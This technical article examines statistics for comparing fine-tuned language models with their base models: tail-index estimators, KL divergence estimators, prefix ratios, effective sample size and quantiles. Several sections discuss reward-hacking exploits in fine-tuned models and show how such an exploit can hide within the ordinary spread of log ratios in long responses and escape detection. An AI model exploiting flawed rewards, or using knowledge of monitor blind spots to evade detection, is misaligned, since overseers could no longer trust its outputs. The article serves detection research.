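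The two means are s² apart, which is s standard deviations. At s = 1, responses from the base and fine-tuned models have broadly similar log ratios. At s = 3, only one base response in about 740 has a log ratio as high as the average fine-tuned response, and at s = 5 only one in 3.5 million does. The two models' typical outputs therefore become easier to tell apart as texts get longer, even when the change per token stays the same.

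### What the estimators report

Estimators of k see only the part of the tail that the sample reaches. Let z be the threshold, measured in standard deviations of log W above its mean, and let h be the normal hazard at z, meaning the normal density at z divided by the probability of exceeding z. A standard normal variable that exceeds z has an average value of h. The Hill estimator is the average log excess over the threshold, so for a lognormal ratio it gives about

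s(h − z).

For the generalized Pareto fit, the relevant quantity is the local shape of the tail at the threshold. Belzile and Davison (2020), in *Improved inference on risk measures for univariate extremes*, explain that fitted shapes tend to be closer to this local value than to the limit. To find it, divide the probability of exceeding w by the density at w, then take the derivative with respect to w. For a lognormal ratio, the quotient is sw/h, and its derivative is

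s/h − 1 + z/h.

The last two terms together give the local tail shape of log W, which is negative. Belzile and Davison (2026) note in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis* that normal data approach their limiting shape of zero so slowly that fitted shapes are negative in practice. The first term, s/h, comes from taking the exponential of log W, and it makes the tail shape of W positive once s is large enough.

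For a sample of 4,000 responses, the usual rule selects the 190 largest ratios (4.75%), which gives z ≈ 1.67 and h ≈ 2.08. The Hill estimate is about 0.41s, and the local shape is about 0.48s − 0.20. The true k is 0 in every row of the table.

| s | KL divergence (nats) | Tokens if σ = 0.1 | Hill estimate | Local shape at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 25 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 100 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
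| 1.7 | 1.4 | 289 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 2 | 400 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 900 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| 5 | 12.5 | 2,500 | 2.07 | 2.20 |

The Hill estimate passes 0.7, the usual limit for k-hat, when s is about 1.7, which is a KL divergence of only 1.4 nats, or about 285 tokens at σ = 0.1. The local shape at the threshold passes 0.7 at s = 1.87, or about 350 tokens. A fit to all 190 values gives a lower shape because the local shape declines farther out in the tail. At s = 2, the fitted shape is about 0.65 by numerical calculation, compared with a local shape of 0.76 at the threshold. The k-hat estimate should therefore pass 0.7 a little above s = 2, at a KL divergence of roughly 2.3 nats, or 460 tokens.

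Larger samples correct the estimate very slowly. At s = 3, if the number of tail values follows the same rule, the Hill estimate falls from 1.24 with 4,000 responses to 0.91 with 1 million and 0.77 with 100 million.

The estimate also depends on how many values the analyst includes. *Heavy Tailed Distributions in Finance* (2015) reports simulations with samples of 10,000, in which the average Hill estimate rose from 0.37 with the 100 largest values to 1.39 with about 1,600. The paper warns that a Hill estimate typical of a heavy tail does not prove the tail is heavy.

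*Gibrat's law for cities* (2009) compares a lognormal distribution with the populations of US cities, which are a better candidate for a power law. The Hill estimate stayed near 0.7 over roughly the thousand largest cities. For ten lognormal samples with s = 1.25, it rose steadily as the calculation included more values, and it should approach zero only for the very largest values. The formula above gives 0.52 for the top 5% of such a sample, 0.42 for the top 1% and 0.35 for the top 0.1%.

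Neither formula depends on the mean of log W. A lognormal ratio has the same s under both models, so its estimated index should be the same for base and fine-tuned samples. For a power law, an index of k under base samples becomes k/(1 − k) under fine-tuned ones. An estimate of 0.6 from base samples would stay at 0.6 under fine-tuned samples for a lognormal ratio but rise to 1.5 for a true power law.

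### Samples too small for the limit theorems

Statisticians call a sample pre-asymptotic when it is too small for the limit theorems behind an estimator to apply. A lognormal ratio has finite variance, so the error in its sample mean eventually shrinks like 1/√S, but this may require a larger sample size S than anyone will ever collect.

Ratios can look heavy-tailed even when they have a maximum. *Pareto-k̂ as practical pre-asymptotic diagnostic of Monte Carlo estimates* (Vehtari, 2022) points out that the maximum may lie far beyond anything in the sample. Vehtari and colleagues demonstrated this with a normal target and a Student t source with 7 degrees of freedom, in 1 to 1,024 dimensions. The t distribution has heavier tails than the normal, so the ratio always has a maximum and the true k is negative. Yet with 10,000 draws, k-hat rose with the number of dimensions and eventually exceeded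 1. By 128 dimensions, only a few draws carried noticeable weight. At 1,024 dimensions, the maximum ratio was about 2 × 10^77.

These high values of k-hat are a valid warning about the average of W, but they do not show that W has a power-law tail. For a lognormal ratio, the variance of W is exp(s²) − 1. With 4,000 base responses, the standard error of the mean of W is 12% at s = 2, close to the 10% error behind the usual limit on k-hat, and 142% at s = 3.

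Vehtari and colleagues also cite proofs that importance sampling needs roughly exp(KL) draws, under certain assumptions. For a lognormal ratio, this is exp(σ²T/2), which grows exponentially with the text's length T. At σ = 0.1, a text of 2,500 tokens needs about 270,000 draws, and one of 5,000 tokens needs about 70 billion.

Particle filters have the same problem. These methods track a changing system, such as the weather, by simulating many possible states and weighting each by how well it explains the observations. *Particle Filters and Data Assimilation* (2017) explains that with d observations, the log weights are often approximately normal, with a standard deviation that grows like √d. The gap between the two largest log weights grows too, so one state ends up with almost all the weight. *Curse-of-dimensionality revisited* (2008) proved that this collapse occurs when the number of simulated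 states is too small relative to d. In the simplest Gaussian case, the number of states needed to avoid it grows exponentially with d.

### Evidence from variational inference

The most detailed study of pre-asymptotic ratios comes from variational inference, which approximates a complicated probability distribution with a simpler one. In *Challenges and Opportunities in High-dimensional Variational Inference*, Dhaka, Catalina and colleagues (2021) examined the ratio of the target's density to the approximation's. They argue that reliability depends on how this ratio behaves at practical sample sizes, even if the ratio is bounded or has finite variance.

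Their argument starts from the skew of a heavy-tailed ratio, where most draws are below the mean and a few enormous ones make up the difference. A sample average is unbiased, meaning it would be correct on average over endlessly repeated samples. But most individual samples contain too few of the enormous draws, so their averages are too low. In their simulations of generalized Pareto ratios, averages were far below the true mean when k exceeded 0.7, even with a million draws.

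The shortfall is slight when k is just above 0.7 and severe as k approaches 1. In a Pareto distribution, the largest one-millionth of values contributes about 1.6% of the mean when k = 0.7, 25% when k = 0.9 and 50% when k = 0.95. A typical sample of a million draws misses most of this contribution.

The effect also depends on what the analyst averages. Raising a ratio to the power α multiplies its tail index by α, so an average of W² is much less reliable than an average of W. Taking the logarithm removes the heavy tail. Dhaka and colleagues therefore predicted that the exclusive KL divergence would be easier to estimate than the inclusive KL divergence. The exclusive divergence averages the log ratio over draws from the approximation, while the inclusive divergence also weights each log ratio by the ratio itself. They expected the chi-squared divergence, which depends on the squared ratio,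 to be even harder to estimate.

The first test of these predictions used normal distributions in 1 to 50 dimensions, where every pair of variables had a correlation of 0.5. The approximation treated the variables as independent, so the mismatch grew with each added dimension. Exact formulas gave the best approximation for each divergence, which ruled out poor optimization as an explanation. As the number of dimensions increased, estimates of the inclusive KL and chi-squared divergences became much more biased and variable, while estimates of the exclusive KL divergence worsened only moderately. k-hat rose quickly for approximations chosen to minimize the inclusive KL divergence but stayed fairly stable for those chosen to minimize the exclusive KL divergence.

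A second experiment used a regression model with 2 to 50 coefficients and a heavy-tailed target. The estimated index, k-hat, generally rose with the number of coefficients. Normalizing flows, a flexible type of approximation, had a low k-hat below 20 dimensions when fitted with the exclusive KL divergence, but an infinite one when fitted with the inclusive KL divergence. On statistical models of real data sets, which had up to 90 dimensions, normalizing flows still had a large k-hat in the higher-dimensional cases. Importance sampling often improved the estimates even when k-hat was high, but Dhaka and colleagues caution against expecting much accuracy in those cases.

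Dhaka and colleagues did not explore applications to neural networks, so their results apply to language models only through the shared mathematics, in which small mismatches accumulate across many dimensions or tokens. The comparison is also limited because adding dimensions did not raise k-hat equally for every approximation. The size and arrangement of the mismatch matter as well as the number of terms.

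### Where the normal approximation breaks down

Dependence between tokens is less of a problem for the √T rule than it might seem. Each token's log ratio has an expected value given the preceding text. When the text is sampled from the base model, deviations from these expected values are uncorrelated, even if the tokens are strongly dependent, so the variances of the deviations add.

Dependence between tokens can make the tail heavier than a single lognormal's when some responses accumulate much larger changes than others. For example, a response may enter a subject or style that fine-tuning altered heavily and stay there for hundreds of tokens. The log ratios in the sample then come from a mixture of normal distributions with different means and standard deviations. Mixing short and long responses can have the same effect.

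A second problem is that a few tokens may account for most of the change. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compared next-token distributions before and after reinforcement learning on math problems. More than 83% of positions were nearly unchanged under one training method and more than 98% under another. The changes were largest on average near the start of a response, with a smaller increase near the end. Training on example answers changed many more positions than reinforcement learning did.

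Suppose 2% of the positions in a 1,000-token response account for all the variation. An overall σ of 0.1 per token then requires a standard deviation of about 0.7 at each of those 20 positions. A sum of 20 large, uneven terms may be much further from a normal distribution than a sum of 1,000 small ones. Nearly unchanged positions can still matter in long texts, because a standard deviation of 0.01 per token adds up to 1 over 10,000 tokens.

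The opening words of a response can be especially influential. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) found in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* that the difference between a base model and the same model after reinforcement learning was largest at the first two tokens. Training raised the probability of an opening that ends in "Okay" from 0.14 to 0.65 in a 7-billion-parameter model, and the probability of an opening that begins with "Alright" from 0.04 to 0.58 in a 14-billion-parameter model.

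If the first pair of probabilities applied to a single prompt, the "Okay" opening would multiply W by 4.6, and other openings would multiply it by 0.41 on average. The choice of opening alone would then give the log ratio a standard deviation of 0.84, about the same as 70 tokens with σ = 0.1 each. But a choice between two factors doesn't produce a bell-shaped distribution, and it adds no tail beyond the factor of 4.6. The change in openings was also useful. When Wang and colleagues supplied the opening tokens to the 7-billion-parameter base model, its accuracy on a math benchmark rose from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for the reinforcement-learned version.

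The approximation is least certain in the far tail, which affects the estimators most. A central limit theorem describes the middle of a distribution and can fail badly at the extremes. Of the 190 ratios that k-hat uses in a sample of 4,000, about 91 should be more than two standard deviations above the mean. Mao and colleagues found slightly heavier tails in this range than the normal distribution predicts, which would raise the estimates. The true ratio also has a maximum, so it cannot be exactly lognormal. The formulas above are therefore a guide to the estimates to expect at practical sample sizes, but they do not describe the largest possible ratios.

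### What to expect from ordinary fine-tuning

Even a few training updates may produce a high estimate. With the σ of 0.0304 that Mao and colleagues measured, and by the formula for 4,000 responses, the Hill estimate passes 0.7 at about 3,100 tokens and k-hat does at about 5,000. Their training runs allowed responses of up to 18,000 tokens. If fine-tuning moved the model 0.05 nats per token from its base, σ would be about 0.32 and k-hat would pass 0.7 within about 50 tokens.

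Ordinary fine-tuning is therefore expected to produce a high k-hat on long responses, whether or not the reward is flawed. Response length can also make the estimates for two models differ when each is scored on its own responses. Replies from Yoon and colleagues' smallest model averaged 485 tokens originally, 152 under the plain reward and 1,677 under the likelihood bonus. At σ = 0.1, sets of 4,000 replies, all of the same length within each set, would give Hill estimates of 0.91, 0.51 and 1.70 at those lengths, respectively. The terse hacked replies would appear to have the lightest tail and the repetitive ones the heaviest, purely because of their length.

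The ordinary spread of log ratios among long texts can also hide a real exploit. For example, an exploit that fine-tuning has made a million times more probable has a log ratio of 13.8, which we can compare with the log ratios of ordinary responses from the fine-tuned model at σ = 0.1.

| Length of ordinary responses | Mean log ratio | Standard deviation | Exploit's position above the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
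| 100 tokens | 0.5 | 1 | 13.3 standard deviations |
| 900 tokens | 4.5 | 3 | 3.1 standard deviations |
| 2,500 tokens | 12.5 | 5 | 0.3 standard deviations |

The exploit would be unmistakable among 100-token responses, but about four in ten ordinary 2,500-token responses would have a larger ratio than the exploit.

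## Estimates that hold up on long texts

For responses of a few thousand tokens, the measured tail of W depends mostly on length. Several related quantities are still measurable because they use the log ratio, cover only part of the response, or compare models only a few updates apart. The calculations below assume a lognormal ratio, 4,000 responses and a per-token standard deviation of σ = 0.1, so the spread s of the log ratio is 1 at 100 tokens and 4.5 at 2,000. The test case is again the millionfold exploit, which has a log ratio of 13.8 and now appears in 1% of the fine-tuned model's responses.

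### KL divergence from fine-tuned samples

The simplest estimate of the KL divergence is the average log ratio over responses from the fine-tuned model. Its error grows in proportion to the square root of length, while the KL divergence grows in proportion to length, so the relative error shrinks as texts get longer. With 4,000 responses, the estimate is 0.5 ± 0.016 nats at 100 tokens, an error of 3%, and 10 ± 0.07 nats at 2,000 tokens, an error of 0.7%.

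With only a few responses, this average can be negative, although the true KL divergence cannot. Many training programs avoid this by adding 1/W − 1 to each log ratio. This term has mean zero over the fine-tuned model's responses, and the sum is never negative. But the term uses the ratio itself, not its logarithm, so its variance grows exponentially with length.

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, use a safer method called Rao–Blackwellization, which replaces a random quantity with its average given part of the information. At each position, they replace the log ratio of the token that the model happened to draw with an exact sum over the whole vocabulary:

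sum over all tokens v of π(v | text so far) × log [π(v | text so far) / π0(v | text so far)].

The estimate for the response is the total of these sums over all positions. In the earlier example with tokens A, B and C, the sampled log ratio is −0.18, −0.21 or 1.90, depending on the draw. The exact sum is 0.23 whichever token is drawn, and it always includes the large change in token C's probability, although only one draw in five produces C.

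The estimate is correct on average because averaging over the possible next tokens doesn't change the expected value at any position, so it doesn't change the expected total. At a single position, this averaging can't increase the variance, because the variance of any quantity equals the variance of its conditional average plus a term that is never negative.

The variance of the total can rise, because the terms at different positions can be correlated. Amini and colleagues also say that it can never rise, but *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) gives a counterexample with two-token texts. The probabilities below reproduce the counterexample's values.

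| First token | Fine-tuned model | Base model | Second token | Log ratio | Exact-sum estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1/4 | Both models always write the same one | 0.69 | 0.14 |
| B | 1/2 | 3/4 | The fine-tuned model always writes one that the base model writes a third of the time | 0.69 | 1.24 |

Every text that the fine-tuned model can write has W = 2, so the plain log ratio has no variance, because the difference at the first token exactly cancels the difference at the second. The exact sum averages out the first difference but keeps the second, so it does have variance.

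The method helped in practice. Amini and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT-2 model to write positive movie reviews and drew 4,000 responses to each of 512 prompts. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of each estimate when computed from one response per prompt.

| Estimator | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|
| Average log ratio | 6.76 ± 0.16 |
| With 1/W − 1 added | 6.28 ± 2.54 |
| With the best multiple of 1/W − 1 added | 6.76 ± 0.16 |
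| Exact sums | 6.76 ± 0.11 |

The exact sums roughly halved the variance, as doubling the number of responses would. The 2026 paper reproduced this reduction and lowered the standard deviation by a further 7% by fitting a multiplier for the correction.

The second row shows how a ratio can make an estimate unreliable. An average of 6.28 instead of 6.76 implies that 1/W averaged only about 0.52 in the sample, although its true average is 1. Amini and colleagues attribute the bias to numerical instability and the large variance to rare negative reviews that were much more probable before fine-tuning. Those reviews may also explain part of the bias, since the average is too low when a sample contains too few of them.

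The exact sums require both models' full next-token distributions. The extra arithmetic is small compared with running the models, but the program should add up the terms as it goes, because storing every probability for a 2,000-token response would take about 100 million numbers per model with GPT-2's vocabulary.

The estimate requires more care as a training penalty than as a measurement. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) points out that a penalty computed token by token ignores how each token affects the text after it, so its gradient is only part of the correct one. Amini and colleagues derive a gradient that includes this effect. In their experiments, training varied less between runs with this gradient than with the usual estimate.

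Even a precise estimate of the KL divergence is little help in detecting a rare exploit in long text. At 100 tokens, the test exploit raises the KL divergence from 0.5 to about 0.62 nats, nearly five standard errors. At 2,000 tokens, ordinary responses have an average log ratio of 10, so the exploit adds only about 0.03 nats, less than half a standard error.

### Token-level ratios

The spread of single-token ratios does not depend on response length, and longer responses provide more tokens to measure. But tokens from the same response are not independent, so 4,000 responses of 2,000 tokens each are equivalent to far fewer than 8 million independent measurements.

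A token ratio is a poor substitute for W because it leaves out how probable the preceding text was. Shen and colleagues analyze this omission in reinforcement learning, where the ratio compares the current model with the older version that wrote the response. Multiplying out the product of token ratios gives 1, plus each ratio's difference from 1, plus products of those differences. Token-level methods drop these products and every term that links the ratio at one position to the gradient at another. This approximation is reasonable when the ratios are close to 1 and the text is short, but often neither condition holds in training on long reasoning problems.

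Whether token ratios reveal an exploit depends on how the change in likelihood is distributed across tokens. If one token accounts for the whole millionfold change, its ratio stands out however long the text is. If the change is spread evenly over 100 tokens, each ratio is only about 1.15, which is inside PPO's usual clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2. Harmless changes in formatting or opening words can also produce large token ratios, so a reviewer needs to read the text around each one.

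### Ratios of prefixes

A prefix ratio is the product of the first t token ratios in a response. It equals the probability that the fine-tuned model writes those t tokens divided by the probability that the base model does. Unlike a token ratio, it is an exact likelihood ratio, and it averages 1 over responses sampled from the base model.

*Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) proves that the prefix ratio, the likelihood ratio for the first t tokens, has a lower variance than the ratio for the whole response whenever the two models differ somewhere after position t. The whole ratio is the prefix ratio times the ratio for the remaining tokens. This second factor averages 1 over the base model's continuations of any prefix, so it adds variance without changing the average.

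If the token ratios are independent and each has variance δ, the variance of the whole ratio for H tokens is larger than that of the prefix ratio by a factor of

((1 + δ)^H − 1) / ((1 + δ)^t − 1).

For a prefix of 100 tokens and a response of 2,000, this factor is close to H/t = 20 when the two models are almost identical. With σ = 0.1, δ is about 0.01 and the factor is about 280 million. The standard deviation of the likelihood ratio is then 1.3 for the prefix and about 22,000 for the whole response.

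Zhang, Ye and colleagues use prefix ratios in reinforcement learning, with the previous version of the model in place of the base model. The gradient at each token needs correcting only for the text up to that token, so the prefix ratio gives the right gradient on average. The spread of the log ratio still grew with position, and they limited the ratios to a band whose width on the log scale grows with the square root of position. On math problems that allowed Python, their method had the best average score among those they compared, with models of 4 and 14 billion parameters.

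Computing the likelihood ratio between a fine-tuned model and its base on a fixed prefix removes much of the effect of response length. The calculation uses the first 100 tokens of each response, or the whole response if it is shorter. A test exploit within that prefix stands out as clearly in a 2,000-token response as in a 100-token one. An exploit that begins later, such as a false claim of success at the end of a long answer, has no effect on the prefix ratio. Researchers can look for late exploits by applying the same calculation to later windows, such as tokens 1,901 to 2,000, given the text before them.

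### Length-normalized ratios

Some training methods use the geometric mean of the token ratios, which is the T-th root of W for a response of T tokens. Its logarithm is the average log ratio per token. The standard deviation of this average is σ/√T, which falls from 0.01 at 100 tokens to 0.002 at 2,000.

Shen and colleagues identify a bias in using this root as an importance weight. Two responses with the same average log ratio per token get the same weight, whatever their lengths. With an average of 0.05 nats per token, for example, the weight is 1.05 at both 100 and 2,000 tokens, but the true ratio is about 150 at 100 tokens and 3 × 10^43 at 2,000. As responses get longer, the weights all approach the same constant, so they no longer distinguish between responses.

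The best-known method of this kind, Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), limits the normalized ratio to a narrow band. Shen and colleagues used limits equivalent to 0.9997 and 1.0004. The same limits constrain W less as responses get longer. They allow W to range from 0.74 to 1.49 for a response of 1,000 tokens, and from 0.05 to 55 for one of 10,000 tokens.

Shen and colleagues tested the effect by adding normalization to their own method, VESPO, which smoothly reduces the influence of extreme weights. The unnormalized version trained stably. The version that divided the log ratio by T collapsed around step 350, and the version that divided it by √T had repeated gradient spikes. They attribute the instability to long responses, which dominated the updates and pushed the model toward even longer ones. But normalization also moves every weight close to 1, where VESPO barely reduces a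 weight's influence, so the collapse may partly come from losing that protection.

Normalization also removes the tail that k-hat is meant to measure. Taking the T-th root divides the tail index by T, so k = 0.7 becomes 0.0007 for responses of 1,000 tokens. The normalized ratio ranks responses of equal length exactly as W does, so it provides no new information about them. It is more useful for comparing responses of different lengths, where it can pick out short, strange replies such as the one-word "config" that Yoon and colleagues found. An exploit that occupies one sentence of a long answer barely changes the normalized ratio.

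### Effective sample size as a training monitor

The effective sample size (ESS) measures how evenly the likelihood ratios W share the total weight. It is not useful for comparing a fine-tuned model with its base on long texts, because a hacked model and a harmless one would both have a very small ESS. For base responses of 100 tokens, the ESS is about 37% of the sample size. At 2,000 tokens, the true fraction is about 2 in a billion, though a sample of 4,000 responses typically has an ESS of about 5.

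ESS is more useful for comparing versions of a model that are only a few updates apart. *Stable Asynchrony* studies training in which one copy of the model generates responses while another trains on them, so the responses come from a version several updates old. When a 7-billion-parameter model trained on math problems with responses up to 10 updates old, the ESS declined and then collapsed. The KL divergence between the two copies then spiked, and accuracy dropped sharply. A 1.5-billion-parameter model failed in the same way with responses up to 12 updates old. Both runs already capped the ratios at 8 for training but calculated the ESS from the uncapped values.

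The ESS can be low even with no delay. As a reference, the researchers measured it with the two copies at the same version, before applying their remedy. It was 100% of the batch for responses of up to 2,048 tokens, but only 55% in a task with tool use and responses of up to 12,288 tokens. For a lognormal ratio, 55% corresponds to a spread of s = 0.77, which here would come from differences between the generation and training software. Monitoring therefore requires a separate reference value for each task and length limit.

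The remedy multiplies the learning rate by the square root of the ratio of the current ESS to the reference ESS, so an ESS at a quarter of the reference halves the learning rate. Combined with a second variance-reduction technique, this kept training stable with responses up to 128 updates old. The model scored 71.6% on a math benchmark with a delay of 10 updates and 72.0% with no delay. In another run, a fixed low learning rate produced a similar ESS but slower learning and lower accuracy, so a healthy ESS does not guarantee good training.

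ESS can also be more informative than the number of updates between versions. *PipelineRL* (Piché, Kamalloo et al., 2025) updated the generating model partway through its responses. Some tokens came from much older versions than in ordinary training with 8 updates per batch, yet the ESS was similar. In ordinary training with 16 updates per batch, and especially with 32, the ESS fell as training went on. With 64, training diverged.

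A rapidly spreading exploit could also lower the ESS. If its rate rises from 0.1% to 10% between the version that wrote the responses and the current one, and nothing else changes, a single example in a batch of 512 responses has a ratio of 100 and reduces the ESS to about 30. About 60% of batches would contain no example and show no drop. An exploit that spreads slowly over hundreds of updates would never cause a noticeable drop. An ordinary training failure can cause the same drop as a fast-spreading exploit.

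### Quantiles of the log ratio

Quantiles describe the distribution of the log ratio without averaging it. The 99.5th percentile, for example, is the value that one response in 200 exceeds. With 4,000 responses, its standard error is about 0.08s, which grows only with the square root of length. Taking the exponential of this percentile gives the same percentile of W. The coverage profile of Chen and colleagues contains the same information, but it fixes a ratio and reports the share of responses above it.

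Among ordinary responses from the fine-tuned model, the 99.5th percentile of the log ratio is about 3.1 at 100 tokens. Adding the test exploit raises it to 13.8, because the exploit makes up more than 0.5% of the responses. The 95th percentile would hardly move, so the choice of percentile limits how rare a detectable exploit can be. At 2,000 tokens, the 99.5th percentile is about 21.5 without the exploit and almost the same with it, since many ordinary responses have log ratios above 13.8.

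Quantiles also separate the middle of the distribution from its tail. Half the distance between the 16th and 84th percentiles estimates s for a normal distribution, and a 1% exploit hardly changes this estimate. The ordinary standard deviation is less suitable because a few extreme log ratios can inflate it. At 100 tokens, the test exploit raises it from 1 to about 1.7.

### A baseline matched to the spread

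Widely spread log ratios should produce a high k-hat, so the natural baseline is the k-hat of a lognormal ratio with the same spread. The procedure below is inferred from the lognormal formulas and is not an established method.

1. Sort the responses into narrow bands of length. From 450 to 550 tokens, for example, √T varies by only about 10%.
2. In each band, estimate s from the 16th and 84th percentiles of the log ratio.
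3. Simulate many lognormal samples with this s and the same number of responses, and run the same k-hat program on each.
4. Subtract the average simulated k-hat from the observed one, and compare the excess with the variation among the simulated values.

With 4,000 responses in a band and σ = 0.1, the expected k-hat is about 0.2 at 100 tokens, 0.6 at 400, 1.0 at 900 and 1.5 at 2,000. An observed k-hat of 0.95 would be well above the expected value at 400 tokens, where the standard error is about 0.12, but normal at 900 tokens, even though it is far above the usual limit of 0.7.

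Results from Amini and colleagues allow a rough check of the lognormal assumption. If each prompt's ratio is lognormal, the variance of its log ratio is twice its KL divergence. With an average KL divergence of 6.76, averaging the log ratios of one response from each of 512 prompts should give a standard deviation of √(2 × 6.76/512), or 0.163, and they measured 0.16. The match supports the relation between spread and KL divergence in one small model, but it doesn't test the shape of the tail.

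Subtracting the baseline reduces false alarms caused by length but does not reveal a hidden exploit. At 2,000 tokens, the test exploit's log ratio of 13.8 is below the threshold of about 17.5 for the largest ratios in a fine-tuned sample, so k-hat hardly changes. Applying the same procedure to prefixes or windows of 100 tokens would help, because the ordinary spread of log ratios is small at that length.

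A positive excess can also have a harmless cause, since fine-tuning may have changed some subjects or prompts more than others. Estimating s separately for each prompt removes some of this effect, but it requires many responses per prompt.

The table compares the quantities under the assumptions used throughout: σ = 0.1, 4,000 responses and no exploit. Values after ± are standard errors.

| Quantity | Sampling model | At 100 tokens | At 2,000 tokens | What it can reveal |
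|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence, average log ratio | Fine-tuned | 0.5 ± 0.016 nats | 10 ± 0.07 nats | Overall distance from the base model |
| KL divergence, exact sums | Fine-tuned | Same value, usually a smaller error | Same value, usually a smaller error | Overall distance, and the positions where the models differ |
| Token log ratio | Either | Spread of 0.1 | Spread of 0.1 | Single tokens that became much more probable |
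| Log ratio of the first 100 tokens | Either; fine-tuned for exploits | Spread of 1 | Spread of 1 | Exploits that begin early |
| Average log ratio per token | Either; fine-tuned for exploits | Spread of 0.01 | Spread of 0.002 | Short replies made of unusual tokens |
| ESS of W | Base | About 37% of the sample | About 5 responses | Large overall change in short texts; between successive versions, sudden change |
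| 99.5th percentile of the log ratio | Fine-tuned | 3.1 ± 0.08 | 21.5 ± 0.34 | Exploits in more than 0.5% of responses, if ordinary ratios are smaller |
| k-hat minus its lognormal baseline | Either, within one length band | Baseline of about 0.2 | Baseline of about 1.5 | A tail heavier than the ordinary spread would produce |

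## Checks before believing a tail-index difference

When two models have identical tails with a true k of 0.5, sampling error alone typically puts their estimates of k about 0.15 apart with 4,000 responses each. Other errors persist in much larger samples, so a higher k-hat for a hacked model than for a harmless one is weak evidence of a heavier tail until a researcher has ruled them out.

In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) proposes checks for such comparisons and applies them to real toxicity scores. These are not likelihood ratios, but Zhou fitted the same generalized Pareto distribution to the largest scores. Zhou asked whether two models can match in average toxicity and in the toxicity of their worst outputs, yet differ in k.

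### Five gates

Four instruction-tuned models, with 3 to 12 billion parameters, each continued 30,000 text openings from RealToxicityPrompts, a standard test set. The Detoxify classifier scored each continuation's toxicity from 0 to 1. Before the full run, Zhou fixed five conditions, called gates, that a pair of models must meet.

| Gate | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Equal means | The 95% confidence interval for the difference in means lies within ±0.10 |
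| Equal tail averages | The 95% interval for the difference in the average of the top tenth of scores lies within ±0.20 |
| Enough exceedances | Each model has at least 500 scores above the threshold |
| Goodness of fit | The Anderson–Darling test does not reject the generalized Pareto distribution at the 5% level |
| Stability | Each estimate of k changes by less than 0.05 when the threshold moves two percentage points up or down |

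A pair that passes all five checks counts as different only if the 95% intervals for k do not overlap and the estimates differ by more than 0.10.

A small sample can easily miss a large difference, so failing to find one is not evidence of equality. The gates for means and tail averages therefore require the whole interval to lie within the tolerance. Zhou calculates the intervals by bootstrapping, which repeats the calculation on many random resamples of the data.

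### A difference that disappeared

Zhou's pilot used 2,000 prompts and one model, Qwen2.5-3B, with and without random noise in the vectors that represent its input. The estimated k was 0.69 without noise and 0.97 with a moderate amount, a difference of 0.28. The goodness-of-fit test did not indicate a problem, with p-values of 0.61 or more. With 30,000 prompts, the estimates were 0.907 and 0.916, a difference of 0.009.

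The pilot had only 100 scores above each threshold. With samples that small, the difference between two estimates of k has a standard error of about 0.26, so a difference of 0.28 is unremarkable. The goodness-of-fit test checks whether some generalized Pareto distribution fits the data, not how precisely the data determine k, and a k of 0.7 and a k of 1 can fit 100 values almost equally well. The confidence intervals did show this imprecision. They ran from 0.24 to 1.00 and from 0.65 to 1.33, so k seemed to differ only when the point estimates were read without them.

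### Scores that cannot exceed 1

The estimates of about 0.9 in the larger sample were also misleading, because Detoxify scores never exceed 1 and a bounded score cannot have a positive tail index. *Web Scale on a Budget* (2026), a paper on evaluating search systems, makes this point about bounded scores and therefore excludes positive values of the index from its own fits. Zhou instead replaced each score s with its logit, log(s/(1 − s)), which has no maximum.

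| Model | k, raw scores, top 5% | Fit p-value | k, logit scale, top 1% | Fit p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.91 | 0.080 | 0.00 | 0.44 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.98 | 0.020 | −0.06 | 0.27 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.93 | 0.004 | −0.10 | 0.83 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 1.21 | 0.002 | −0.18 | 0.25 |

The goodness-of-fit test rejected three of the four raw-score fits but accepted Qwen's, so this test alone would not have caught every case. For Mistral-Nemo, 14% of the top 1% of raw scores were above 0.9, close to the maximum. Its estimate was −1.01 for the top 1%, which corresponds to a uniform distribution, and 1.21 for the top 5%.

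The shape parameter k depends on the measurement scale, so Zhou's conclusion that the true tails are light is too simple. Wadsworth, Tawn and Jonathan (2010), in *Accounting for choice of measurement scale in extreme value modeling*, estimated a shape of −0.12 for North Sea wave heights and 0.11 for their squares, so the same waves appeared to have a maximum on one scale and a heavy tail on the other. For small toxicity scores, the logit is almost the same as the logarithm, and taking logarithms turns any power law into an exponential tail with k = 0. An estimate of k near 0 on the logit scale therefore doesn't rule out a power law among raw scores well below 1.

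A positive k-hat can still usefully describe W because W's maximum is far above any value in a practical sample. But many of the toxicity scores are already close to their maximum.

### One threshold out of five

Zhou compared all six pairs of models on the logit scale at five thresholds, from the top 5% of scores to the top 1%. One of these 30 comparisons met every requirement except stability: Qwen and the 8-billion-parameter Llama model differed by 0.139 at the top 3%. Anyone who tested only that threshold could have published a positive result.

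Qwen's estimate at that threshold was 0.008. Across a wider range of thresholds, its estimates had a standard deviation of 0.168, larger than the difference between the models. Zhou reports that the estimate changed by more than 0.05 at both neighboring thresholds, so the pair failed the stability gate. But the estimate for the top 1% was −0.004, only 0.012 lower, so the failure must have come from the top 5%.

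The stability gate is strict at this threshold. Sampling error would make about half of pairs fail even if both tails followed generalized Pareto distributions exactly, with k near 0. Zhou acknowledges choosing the 0.05 tolerance without a theoretical basis. If a pair fails, its estimates are too unstable to support a claim, but the two tails may still differ.

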